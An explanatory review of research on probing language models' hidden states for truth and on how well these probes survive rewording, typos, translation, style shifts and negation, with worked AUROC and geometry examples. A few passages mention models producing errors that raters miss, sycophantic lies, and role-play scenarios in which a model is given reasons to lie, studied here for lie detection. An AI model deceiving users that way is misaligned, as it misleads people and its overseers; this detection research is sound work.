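# Making Language Models' Internal Truth Representations Robust to Changes in Wording

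## What a truth representation is and how its robustness is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. While it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers that tend to differ in a regular way between true and false sentences. A simple classifier given only these numbers can often distinguish "The city of Paris is in France" from "The city of Paris is in Japan". The model's truth representation is whatever in the numbers makes this possible. The representation is robust if it survives changes in wording, spelling, style or language that preserve a sentence's meaning. Measuring robustness takes care because a classifier can fail on reworded text for reasons unrelated to the representation.

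The idea dates from two papers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for finding a truth signal without labels. The method completes each yes-no question with "Yes" and again with "No", then searches the model's internal numbers for a direction that gives one completion a probability near 1 and the other near 0. It answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Its accuracy also varied about half as much across prompt wordings. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labels in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model.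 One of those models, when asked directly with a few solved examples in the prompt, was about 54% accurate.

Azaria and Mitchell proposed running the classifier alongside a model and marking any sentence that it scores as false. Burns and colleagues worried that training on human text or human ratings can teach a model to output errors that raters miss, so they wanted a way to recover what the model had learned regardless of its output. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, described the goal as determining whether a model believes a given statement. A classifier that works on clean encyclopedia sentences but fails on a misspelled one is not much use for these purposes. Models' answers also often change with trivial rewording, and Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, suspect that fragile internal knowledge is a large part of the cause.

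### Hidden states and probes

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. The value of this vector at one token and one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so its layers produce 320 hidden states for a ten-token sentence. Most studies read the hidden state at the final token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) explains that information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the final position can contain information from the whole sentence.

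To check the choice of position, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and a request to label it. They then replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from a copy of the prompt that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The swaps that pushed the output towards "TRUE" were in three places: over the city name, over the last word of the claim and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. They looked for truth in the hidden states around the full stop, which come after the claim is complete and before the answer begins.

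A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, here truth, from hidden states. The language model itself does not change. Poulis and colleagues use the standard logistic form:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state over the training statements, and w, the truth direction, is a vector of weights that training adjusts until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. The score depends only on how far a hidden state lies along w, so differences at right angles to w don't affect it. Azaria and Mitchell's original classifier was a non-linear probe, a small network with three hidden layers, and has no single truth direction.

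Marks and Tegmark also use a probe that needs no optimisation at all. Average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

w = μ_true − μ_false

The simpler difference-of-means probe is useful because logistic regression looks for the direction that best separates true from false statements, which may not be the direction along which the model encodes truth. Suppose the training statements also vary in another feature, such as topic, whose direction overlaps slightly with the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. Marks and Tegmark found that the two probes classify about equally well, but that intervening along the difference-of-means direction changes the model's outputs more. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, likewise found that classifying by distance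 to the two class averages, after projecting onto a few dimensions, worked practically as well as a trained probe.

A probe that separates true from false statements may have learned something other than truth. The most likely alternative is the probability of the text, since true sentences are often more expected. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. Marks and Tegmark show that the correlation between probability and truth can even reverse. The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to statements about Spanish vocabulary correlates with their truth at 0.95, but at −0.89 when "not" is added. Wording alone can also predict the label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on only the words and letter sequences of several well-known truth datasets. They scored 0.46, no better than chance, on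 statements that place a city in a country. On statements of the form "x is larger than y" they scored 0.99, so a probe that scores 0.99 on that dataset provides very little evidence that it has learned truth.

### P(True)

It is also possible to skip the hidden states and use the model's output. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True), the probability that a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. In the version that Haller and colleagues use, the prompt shows six solved examples, then the statement, then two options: (A) correct and (B) incorrect. It breaks off just where the letter should come. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the model gives to the two letters, then

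P(True) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

The division removes the probability assigned to other tokens. P(True) doesn't require training a classifier, but it measures what the model is disposed to answer, which can differ from what a probe can extract from the model's hidden states.

### AUROC and perplexity

Probes and P(True) both give each statement a score, and AUROC (some papers write AUC) is the usual measure of how well these scores separate true statements from false ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The example below uses invented scores, and its reworded versions move the end of the sentence to the front, as in "In France, the city of Paris is."

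| Statement | Truth | Score, original wording | Score, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Hanoi is in Vietnam | true | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Toronto is in Canada | true | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Athens is in Germany | false | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Tokyo is in Poland | false | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Three true and three false statements make nine true-false pairs. With the original wording, the true statement scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The exception is Toronto, which scores lower than Chicago. After rewording, Hanoi scores lower than Chicago, and Toronto scores lower than both Chicago and Athens. The true statement then scores higher in six pairs, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67.

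AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would not change it, which is what Kadavath and colleagues mean when they say that it does not depend on calibration. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the order is reversed, but the scores still carry information, because flipping the sign of a probe's scores turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9.

On TruthfulQA, a question set built around popular misconceptions, Cho and colleagues report that P(True) scored between 0.44 and 0.64 on this scale across four models, while probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. On three more ordinary datasets, P(True) scored between 0.93 and 0.95 with Qwen2-7B, about the same as methods that read the hidden states. The gap appears when a model is confidently wrong, because P(True) measures the model's confidence and so rates the wrong answer highly.

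The other quantity is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens u₁ … u_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) )

A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Haller and colleagues use perplexity as a proxy for how unlike the training data a statement is, because most developers do not publish that data. They tested this proxy on OLMo, a model whose training corpus is public. Versions of a dataset with higher perplexity tended to contain fewer six-token sequences that are common in the corpus (a correlation of −0.69).

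To score robustness, they alter a dataset in about a dozen ways, compute the average perplexity and the AUROC for each version, and fit a straight line to AUROC against perplexity. A flat line means that truth stays readable however odd the text becomes, and a steep downward slope means that the representation is brittle. The slope can mislead when a model's initial AUROC is near 0.5, which is chance level, because it has little room to fall. They therefore left Llama 3.2 1B, which began at 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes.

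### Separability, probe transfer and steady answers

In the invented table, AUROC drops from 0.89 to 0.67, and the meaning of the drop depends on which probe produced the last column. If it was the old probe, trained on the original wording, the table measures probe transfer, and the drop may be due to the probe. If it was a new probe, trained on reworded statements and tested on other reworded statements, the table measures separability, and the drop points to a problem with the representation.

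A little geometry makes the difference plain. Let u_old be the difference between the average true and the average false hidden state in the original wording, and u_new the same difference after rewording. Take a difference-of-means probe that points along u_old, scaled to length 1, and apply it to the reworded statements. The gap between the average true and average false score is then

gap = α · |u_new|

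where α is the cosine of the angle between u_old and u_new. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) contains a formal proof of this kind of relation. With α at 1 the old probe works as well as a new one would. At 0 it is useless, and below 0 it ranks statements backwards. None of this says anything about |u_new|, which can be as large as ever. Retraining the probe sets α to 1, so what remains is the distance between true and false, relative to the scatter within each group.

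Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of correct and hallucinated answers in a different format. A probe refitted on HaluEval scored 0.99. The two truth directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08, and Cho and colleagues call the failure "one of orientation, not of absence". The two datasets are not rewordings of each other, but the same reasoning applies to changes in wording.

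A probe can fail to transfer even when a single direction would work for both kinds of text. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B probes trained on single domains missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, but one probe trained on all the domains together did well on every dataset. Successful transfer is much better evidence. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish vocabulary, Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97 and Garg's wording-only classifier scored 0.49, so shared wording cannot explain the probes' success.

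Haller and colleagues therefore retrain their probes on each altered version of the text, and find that separability falls under surface changes. This is the right test, but a low score after retraining doesn't quite prove that the representation is damaged, because they pick the best layer on the original text and keep it for the altered text. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable in early layers for simple facts about cities and much later for arithmetic. If typos only delayed the signal by a few layers, this procedure would record a loss.

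A probe's score may also fall because the changed text has lost the information. A couple of typos can turn "Austria" into "Australia", and no reader could then recover the intended claim. Garg shows this with small models that estimate an average effect from simulated studies, where the best possible score can be computed. When the data became noisier, the best score any method could get from the input (measured as the share of variance explained) fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The model's hidden states captured 78% of what was available beyond the simplest cues before the change and 82% after, so the probe's lower score was not evidence of damage. Retraining the probe can make scores harder to interpret. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that when truth coincides with another property on every training example, a refitted probe may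 track either one, and its score then can't be used to determine whether the representation or the probe changed.

Answer consistency, meaning whether a model gives the same answer to every wording of a question, is a separate property. Consistent answers can be wrong, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) identifies questions that models answer confidently and incorrectly under every equivalent phrasing tried. Steady correct answers also don't guarantee steady hidden states. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked 16 models through paraphrases, format changes, added context and other languages. Under some of these changes, accuracy barely moved while the hidden states for individual facts drifted noticeably. Stable hidden states and correct answers are still related. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B first answered correctly,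 it got 83.8% right in new forms when the hidden states were stable and 66.3% when they were not.

A model's answers can also change while its truth signal stays about the same. Burns and colleagues prefixed their prompts with a series of incorrectly answered questions. Most models stayed about as accurate, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of their probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

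The distance hidden states move does not by itself measure damage to the truth representation. Shi and colleagues found that 93% to 96% of the squared drift was common to all facts under a given change, and that a single shift, rotation and rescaling could undo it. Such a rotation can make a previously trained probe fail, but a retrained probe would work as well as before, because true and false statements have moved together and are still as far apart relative to their scatter.

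## How much truth representations degrade when the wording changes

The main evidence that separability falls comes from Haller and colleagues, who compared more than 2,000 probes across ten open models: four Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters), four OLMo models (7 or 13 billion), and two Gemma 3 models (4 and 12 billion). They tested the probes on True-False, Azaria and Mitchell's collection of short statements, and on three multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), OpenBookQA (science questions that need some reasoning), and TruthfulQA. For the benchmarks, they joined each question to one of its candidate answers, and the probe classified the answer as right or wrong.

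They then altered the text in five ways. The table shows the effects on True-False for Llama 3.1 8B, with a non-linear probe that they retrained on each altered version.

| Change | Method | Perplexity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 1 to 5 random character edits | rises | falls in proportion |
| Punctuation noise | a stray mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters | rises | falls in proportion |
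| "Yoda" word order | the end of the sentence moves to the front | rises | falls in proportion |
| Translation | machine translation into French or Spanish | hardly changes | falls more sharply |
| Negation | the statement becomes negative and its label flips | hardly changes | hardly changes |

Before any change in wording, P(True), the linear probe and the non-linear probe all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on True-False with this model. The slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.64 for P(True), and −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about which probe has which slope, but the difference is trivial. Across the four datasets, the non-linear probe's AUROC started between 0.75 and 0.98 and fell on every one.

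To test whether truth representations are more robust for well-learned facts, Haller and colleagues looked at the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly in an ordinary benchmark run. The non-linear probe's AUROC was higher on these questions, but it fell no more slowly as the wording changed, with a slope of −0.67 against −0.53 for all questions. For P(True), the slope was −0.67 on the correctly answered questions and −0.59 on all questions. A correct answer to the standard wording is therefore weak evidence that these methods will still separate true from false statements in other wordings.

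### What the slopes measure

Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardised, but they must be in some other unit. In a regression with one predictor, a standardised slope equals the correlation coefficient, so it can't go below −1. Several of the reported slopes do, including −1.53 on True-False and −5.30 on MMLU for Llama 3.1 70B with the non-linear probe. The reported standard errors are also inconsistent with standardised slopes. A standardised slope of −0.43, fitted to twelve versions of a dataset, would have a standard error of about 0.29, but the reported one is 0.07. Hundredths of AUROC per unit of perplexity is a plausible unit, but the paper gives no formula.

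Despite this problem, AUROC did fall fairly reliably as the text became less expected. On True-False, the slopes and their standard errors imply correlations between perplexity and AUROC of roughly −0.9 for the 8B model and −0.8 for the 70B model. Comparisons of slopes between models, datasets or topics are much less certain because their perplexities cover different ranges.

Suppose that noise triples the perplexity of every text and always lowers AUROC by 20 hundredths. A text that starts at a perplexity of 5 goes up by 10, which gives a slope of −2.0 hundredths per point of perplexity. A text that starts at 20 goes up by 40, which gives −0.5. The slopes differ by a factor of four even though AUROC falls by the same amount.

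The results for individual MMLU subjects are similar. Professional medicine has an average perplexity of 5.0 and a slope of −2.25, and high school US history has 6.3 and −1.80. Electrical engineering has 19.3 and −0.20, and human aging has 18.8 and −0.31. Haller and colleagues infer that subjects with better coverage in the training data are not more robust, and that larger training corpora may therefore not help. But the way the slope is calculated could produce the same pattern even if the subjects were equally robust. Some subjects with flat slopes also had little room to decline, such as college mathematics, where the probe's score started at 0.52.

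Even for the same model and probe, the MMLU slope depends on the comparison. Haller and colleagues found a slope of −1.76 when they compared datasets, and −0.53 when they compared correctly answered questions with all questions. The dataset comparison used only 11 subjects, including three history subjects whose slopes, between −1.80 and −2.04, are among the steepest of all. The −0.53 slope probably covers every subject.

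The same caution applies to the claim that Llama 3.1 70B is the least robust model. Larger models usually predict text better, so their perplexities tend to be lower and span a narrower range, which alone would steepen the slope. Gemma 3 4B appears to be the most robust, with a slope of −0.07 on True-False. But its linear probe has a slope and standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets. Either a probe stuck at chance or extremely high perplexities would produce these numbers, so they are poor evidence of robustness.

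Comparing methods within a single model on the same texts avoids the scaling problem. For Llama 3.1 70B on True-False, the slope was −1.53 for the non-linear probe, −0.98 for the linear probe and −0.37 for P(True). P(True) also had the shallowest slope on the other three datasets. So the largest model could apparently still tell many true statements from false ones when asked, even where a retrained probe could not. P(True) has some advantages, since its prompt includes solved examples and gives the model more tokens to work with. The probes may also have done worse because no layers were tested between layer 28 and the last eight of the model's 80. Either way, some of the apparent collapse in the 70B model probably comes from the probing method. There is no similar evidence for the 8B model, whose P(True) fell faster than the probes on True-False.

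### Medical questions in four styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used natural rewriting instead of noise and reached a milder conclusion. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and internet slang. For example, a textbook question about the usual cause of right-sided heart failure becomes "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the clinician's version.

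Linear probes were trained on the textbook versions of 400 questions, then tested without retraining on all four versions of the other 100. Across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.775 on textbook prose and 0.095 lower on the other styles. The drop was 0.079 when a different language model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the rewriting. AUROC fell by only 0.031 when probes trained on seven medical specialties were tested on eight others.

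The same textbook probes did worse on other exam collections. Their score fell by 0.12 on the medical questions in MMLU and by 0.21, to 0.561, on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions as MedQA-style case descriptions made no difference (0.559). Mishra and colleagues suspect, by elimination, that the drop comes from how each exam's wrong answers are constructed.

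Answer length may also explain part of the drop. Sonnet tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, and word count alone had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on its rewrites, compared with 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers. When Mishra and colleagues trained and tested probes on MedQA's original answers, where word count is also nearly useless, the average AUROC was 0.653 instead of 0.775. They rightly point out that the probes must therefore use more than length. But the drop of 0.21 comes from comparing text that has a length cue with text that lacks one, so it probably overstates the effect of changing the corpus. When Sonnet rewrote 100 MedMCQA items in full, including the answers, the MedQA probes scored 0.727 on them.

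The style result partly carries over to human writing. Mishra and colleagues collected 84 medical questions that people had posted on Reddit, and used Sonnet to turn doctors' replies into short correct and incorrect claims. Without retraining, the probes scored 0.695 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 with Llama-3-8B, similar to their scores on Sonnet's imitation of patients. They scored 0.606 with Gemma-3-4B and 0.542, close to chance, with Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model.

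A detector can work poorly on new wording even when its AUROC drops only modestly, because AUROC doesn't measure whether the detector's cutoff still works. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect answers was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patient language, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on slang. A detector with its cutoff tuned on textbook prose would misclassify many answers to slang questions, even if it mostly ranked correct answers above incorrect ones.

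### Retrained probes and fixed probes

Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on every altered dataset, so their headline result measures separability. The 0.095 in the medical study comes from a fixed probe and measures probe transfer. Mishra and colleagues also trained a probe on each style, which lets us compare the two measures on the same questions. The figures below are averages over the four models, with the best layer chosen for each style.

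| Style | Mean perplexity | AUROC, textbook probe | AUROC, probe trained on that style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Patient | 13.1 | 0.728 | 0.790 |
| Slang | 51.6 | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Clinical note | 62.0 | 0.631 | 0.684 |

Retraining the probe on patient language removes the whole loss, so truth is as readable there as in textbook prose, and the textbook probe is simply misaligned with it. A probe trained on clinical notes still scores 0.096 below the textbook level, so most of the 0.149 loss on those notes is a loss of separability. Averaged over the three styles, about half of the 0.095 drop (0.045) remains after retraining. This split is rough because each underlying AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.06 for a single model. The results still suggest that both sides of the dispute are partly right, because a change of style can misalign a probe without harming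 the representation, and the more extreme styles also make truth harder to read.

A probe trained on a mixture of all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles and lost at most 0.033 on textbook prose. The gain was largest on clinical notes, at 0.122 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.127 for Llama-3-8B. Much of this comparison kept the probe at the layer that works best for textbook prose. When the layer was chosen separately for each style, the average gain was about half as large, at 0.033. Training on the mixture improved the probe but did not make the representation more robust, because the language model itself did not change.

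The two studies also start from very different AUROCs. On True-False, AUROC can fall from at least 0.96 to 0.5, but Mishra and colleagues' probes started at 0.775, only 0.275 above chance. Their drop of 0.095 is more than a third of that margin, so their description, "largely robust", seems generous. The drop on clinical notes is about half of that margin.

Mishra and colleagues' prompts probably helped too. They asked the model whether each answer was medically correct, and read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model replied. The prompt ended with the same words in every style, whereas Haller and colleagues read the last token of a bare statement, which can change with the wording. In Yoda order, for example, a sentence about Paris and France may end in "is" instead of "France". *LLMs Know More than They Show* reports that information about truthfulness is concentrated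 in specific tokens, so a probe at the final position may miss a signal that is present elsewhere in the sentence.

Probe transfer depends heavily on how much the wording changes. Cho and colleagues trained a probe on answers in their original form, then tested it on new questions whose answers had openings such as "Simply put" added, a very mild change that left the answer itself the same. The probe scored 0.926, a fall of about 7%. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that lexical and structural paraphrases reduced transfer to between 0.52 and 0.59, but only for models that had first learned to give wrong answers. Neither experiment retrained the probe on the new wording, so neither measures how separable true and false answers are in that wording.

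### Whether the representation is what breaks

Retraining the probe rules out misalignment as the explanation for Haller and colleagues' results, but a few others remain. The simplest is that the noise destroys information, as when a typo turns "Austria" into "Australia". Haller and colleagues did not measure how much meaning survives, so part of the slope may come from statements that no reader could judge true or false.

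This can't be the whole explanation. Lost information should also hurt P(True), but for the 70B model P(True) declined only about a quarter as steeply as the non-linear probe. Yoda order and translation also preserve the claim, apart from translation errors. Mishra and colleagues tested their rewrites more directly by having two other language models judge whether each wrong answer was still the same wrong answer after rewriting. Removing the doubtful cases changed the average style gap by at most 0.0023.

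Translation damaged the probe more than its small effect on perplexity would predict, so unfamiliarity to the model, at least as perplexity measures it, does not explain all of the damage. In the medical study, the four styles have the same order by perplexity as by lost AUROC, though four styles are too few to establish much. Perplexity was a worse guide across datasets. The two larger models did better on the Reddit questions than on MedMCQA, even though the Reddit questions are further from MedQA on the surface measures that Mishra and colleagues considered.

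Haller and colleagues also repeated part of their analysis using counts of six-token sequences from OLMo's training corpus instead of perplexity. AUROC again fell as the text became less like the corpus, with slopes of 0.36 for P(True) and 0.91 for the non-linear probe. These slopes are positive because a higher count means more familiar text. Haller and colleagues describe this degradation as more pronounced than with perplexity, but they compare it with slopes of −0.64 and −0.46, which belong to Llama 3.1 8B. OLMo 7B Instruct's slopes against perplexity were −0.54 and −1.37, which are larger in magnitude than its count-based slopes. The count-based analysis therefore supports the finding that AUROC falls on less familiar text, but not the claim that the fall is more pronounced.

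The probes may also have been detecting plausibility rather than truth. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, point out that True-False fills fixed templates with randomly chosen wrong values, and so contains absurdities such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They built harder false statements by choosing wrong values to which the language model itself assigns high probability, and found that probes still had difficulty generalising to statements generated by language models. Haller and colleagues also made the task easier by mixing all topics when splitting the data, whereas Azaria and Mitchell tested each probe on a topic absent from its training data. An AUROC of 0.96 or more may therefore overstate how well the model represents truth even before the wording changes.

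If a probe relies on absurdity to identify false statements, noise could remove that cue by making every statement look odd. But the probe's AUROC also fell on TruthfulQA, though from a lower starting point. The wrong answers there include popular misconceptions, which are not absurd, so losing this cue probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

The most serious doubt is whether these probes detect truth or only the recall of a stored association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama. A model that strongly associates him with Chicago may use that association to answer "Chicago" both when completing a sentence about where he studied, which is correct, and when completing one about where he was born, which is wrong. An error about an obscure person is different, because the model has little to recall and produces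 something like a guess.

To separate the two kinds of error, they had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They then blocked information from flowing from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as an association-driven error if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and as an unassociated error otherwise. For Llama, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

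One study trained separate probes to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error. On Llama, three kinds of probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on unassociated errors, but only between 0.58 and 0.69 on association-driven ones. The probability of the answer, which needs no probe, scored 0.86 on unassociated errors and 0.49 on association-driven ones. Each probe was trained on the kind of error it had to detect, so poor transfer can't explain the gap.

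Training the model itself had the same problem. Llama refused 82% of new unassociated errors after being trained to refuse them, but only 33% of new association-driven errors after similar training. Association-driven errors may also be common in practice. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, compared with 1% for the least popular.

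Cheang and colleagues counted an error as association-driven if it depended on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do, so this contrast is partly a result of how they sorted the errors. They checked the resemblance between these errors and correct answers by corrupting the hidden states directly, and found that the same parts of the network mattered for both. Their best probe also scored 0.69, above the 0.5 expected by chance, so the hidden states may carry some information about truth beyond recall, though the evidence suggests they mainly reflect recall. That evidence covers two fairly small models completing short factual sentences.

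Haller and colleagues' negation result does not settle whether the probe detects truth or only association. Adding "not" to "Paris is in France" reverses the statement's truth without weakening the association between Paris and France. But because they retrained the probe on negated statements, a probe that detects only association could score as well as before by flipping its sign.

If the probes do detect recall, typos could make them perform worse by disrupting it. A misspelled name may fail to trigger what the model has stored about its owner, so a true statement would look like an unassociated guess. The fall in AUROC would still reflect a real change inside the model, but the fragile part would be the model's retrieval of facts, which depends on their usual wording, rather than a general representation of truth. A direct test would compare association-driven and unassociated errors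 before and after rewording, but neither Haller and colleagues nor Cheang and colleagues did this.

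## Training better probes on an unchanged model

Haller and colleagues' probes worked on negated statements only after retraining on such statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements usually does badly on negated ones, and often ranks false ones above true ones. Negation changes the meaning, so it is more than a surface change, but it is still the best-understood case of a probe failing to find information that the model has. Researchers have since tried the same remedy, training the probe on more varied data, for many other kinds of change.

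### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann found the problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) when they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's non-linear probe on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model with 60 layers. They trained it on affirmative statements about six topics and tested it on a seventh, scientific facts, where it was 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was only 37% to 41% accurate. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the probe was partly reversing true and false.

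They then added the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose, but only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. That seems right for these probes, but the second experiment was a weak test of whether training on negated statements helps. The added negations made up only about 3% of the training set, which contained more than 16,000 other statements, nearly all affirmative.

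Marks and Tegmark proposed that the hidden states might contain two features. One, f⁺, correlates with truth in both affirmative and negated statements. The other, f⁻, correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. For example, f⁻ could represent close association, since Beijing and China are closely associated whether a sentence affirms or denies that Beijing is in China. If a probe is trained only on affirmative statements, it can rely on either feature because both predict the label. Once the training data also includes negated statements, only f⁺ still does.

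They tested the idea by adding negated statements to a set of statements about cities, and by adding "x is smaller than y" statements to a set of the form "x is larger than y". Average accuracy on other datasets rose both times. For the city statements, most of the gain came from higher accuracy on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, so the probe had mainly learned to handle "not". The gain from the number comparisons is more interesting, because the other datasets look nothing like them.

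A more accurate probe's direction doesn't always influence the model more. Marks and Tegmark added each difference-of-means direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far LLaMA-2-13B moved towards labelling them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it does true statements. Adding negated statements about cities to one probe's training data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85, but adding "smaller than" statements to another's lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26. The researchers found this surprising and had no explanation.

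### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the two-feature idea into an equation for the hidden state h at the end of a statement:

h ≈ μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

Here μ is the average hidden state for statements on that topic with that polarity (affirmative or negated). The label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same when statements are affirmative, but points the opposite way when they are negated.

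With affirmative statements only, p is always 1, so h − μ = τ(t_G + t_P). The two directions always appear together, and a difference-of-means probe will point along their sum. For a negated statement, h − μ = τ(t_G − t_P), and that probe's score is

(t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel, so this is true whatever the angle between the two directions. If t_G is longer than t_P, true negated statements still score above false ones. If the two have equal length, every negated statement scores zero and the probe does no better than chance on them. If t_P is longer, false negated statements score above true ones.

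For example, if t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 2), μ = 0 and there is no scatter between statements, the probe trained only on affirmative statements points along (1, 2).

| Statement | Truth | Hidden state | Score, affirmative-only probe | Score, probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
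| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative-only probe has an AUROC of 1 on the first two rows and 0 on the last two. For a probe trained on all four rows, the true statements average to (1, 0) and the false ones to (−1, 0), so the probe points along t_G. The second coordinate is positive whenever the statement mentions Paris and France together, with or without "not", so t_P here behaves just like Marks and Tegmark's "close association".

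The example also suggests why Levinstein and Herrmann's extra negations helped so little. If a fraction q of the training statements is negated, the difference-of-means direction is t_G + (1 − 2q) · t_P. With q at 3%, "Paris is not in Japan" still scores −2.76, and its score only becomes positive when q passes 37.5%. Their probe was a neural network and need not follow this formula, but training on a few negations among thousands of affirmative statements would do little to reduce its reliance on t_P.

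Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. On topics left out of training, t_G separated true from false with an AUROC close to 1 for both polarities. The AUROC of t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the equation implies. Adding statements with "and" or "or", or German translations, did not reveal a third direction of similar importance. Some truth information remained after both directions were removed, since Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false city statements, but the new direction did not work on other topics.

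Because μ differs between affirmative and negated statements, a single cutoff doesn't suit both. The TTPD classifier therefore learns t_G and a second direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, then fits a logistic regression to the two resulting coordinates. On unseen topics, TTPD was 93.9% accurate, and ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced data was 94.6% accurate. So on text that resembled the training data, most of the benefit came from the balanced data rather than TTPD's design.

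The choice of classifier mattered more on text less like the training data. Bürger and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B role-playing scenarios that sometimes created a reason to lie, such as playing an estate agent who might want to hide a termite problem. TTPD distinguished lies from honest replies with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for a difference-of-means probe and 79% for logistic regression. These figures cover only the 104 of 208 replies that one of the researchers judged unambiguous, so accuracy on all 208 would probably be lower. TTPD was trained only on English data, but its accuracy was only a few percentage points lower on German statements than on English ones.

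### Differences between layers and models

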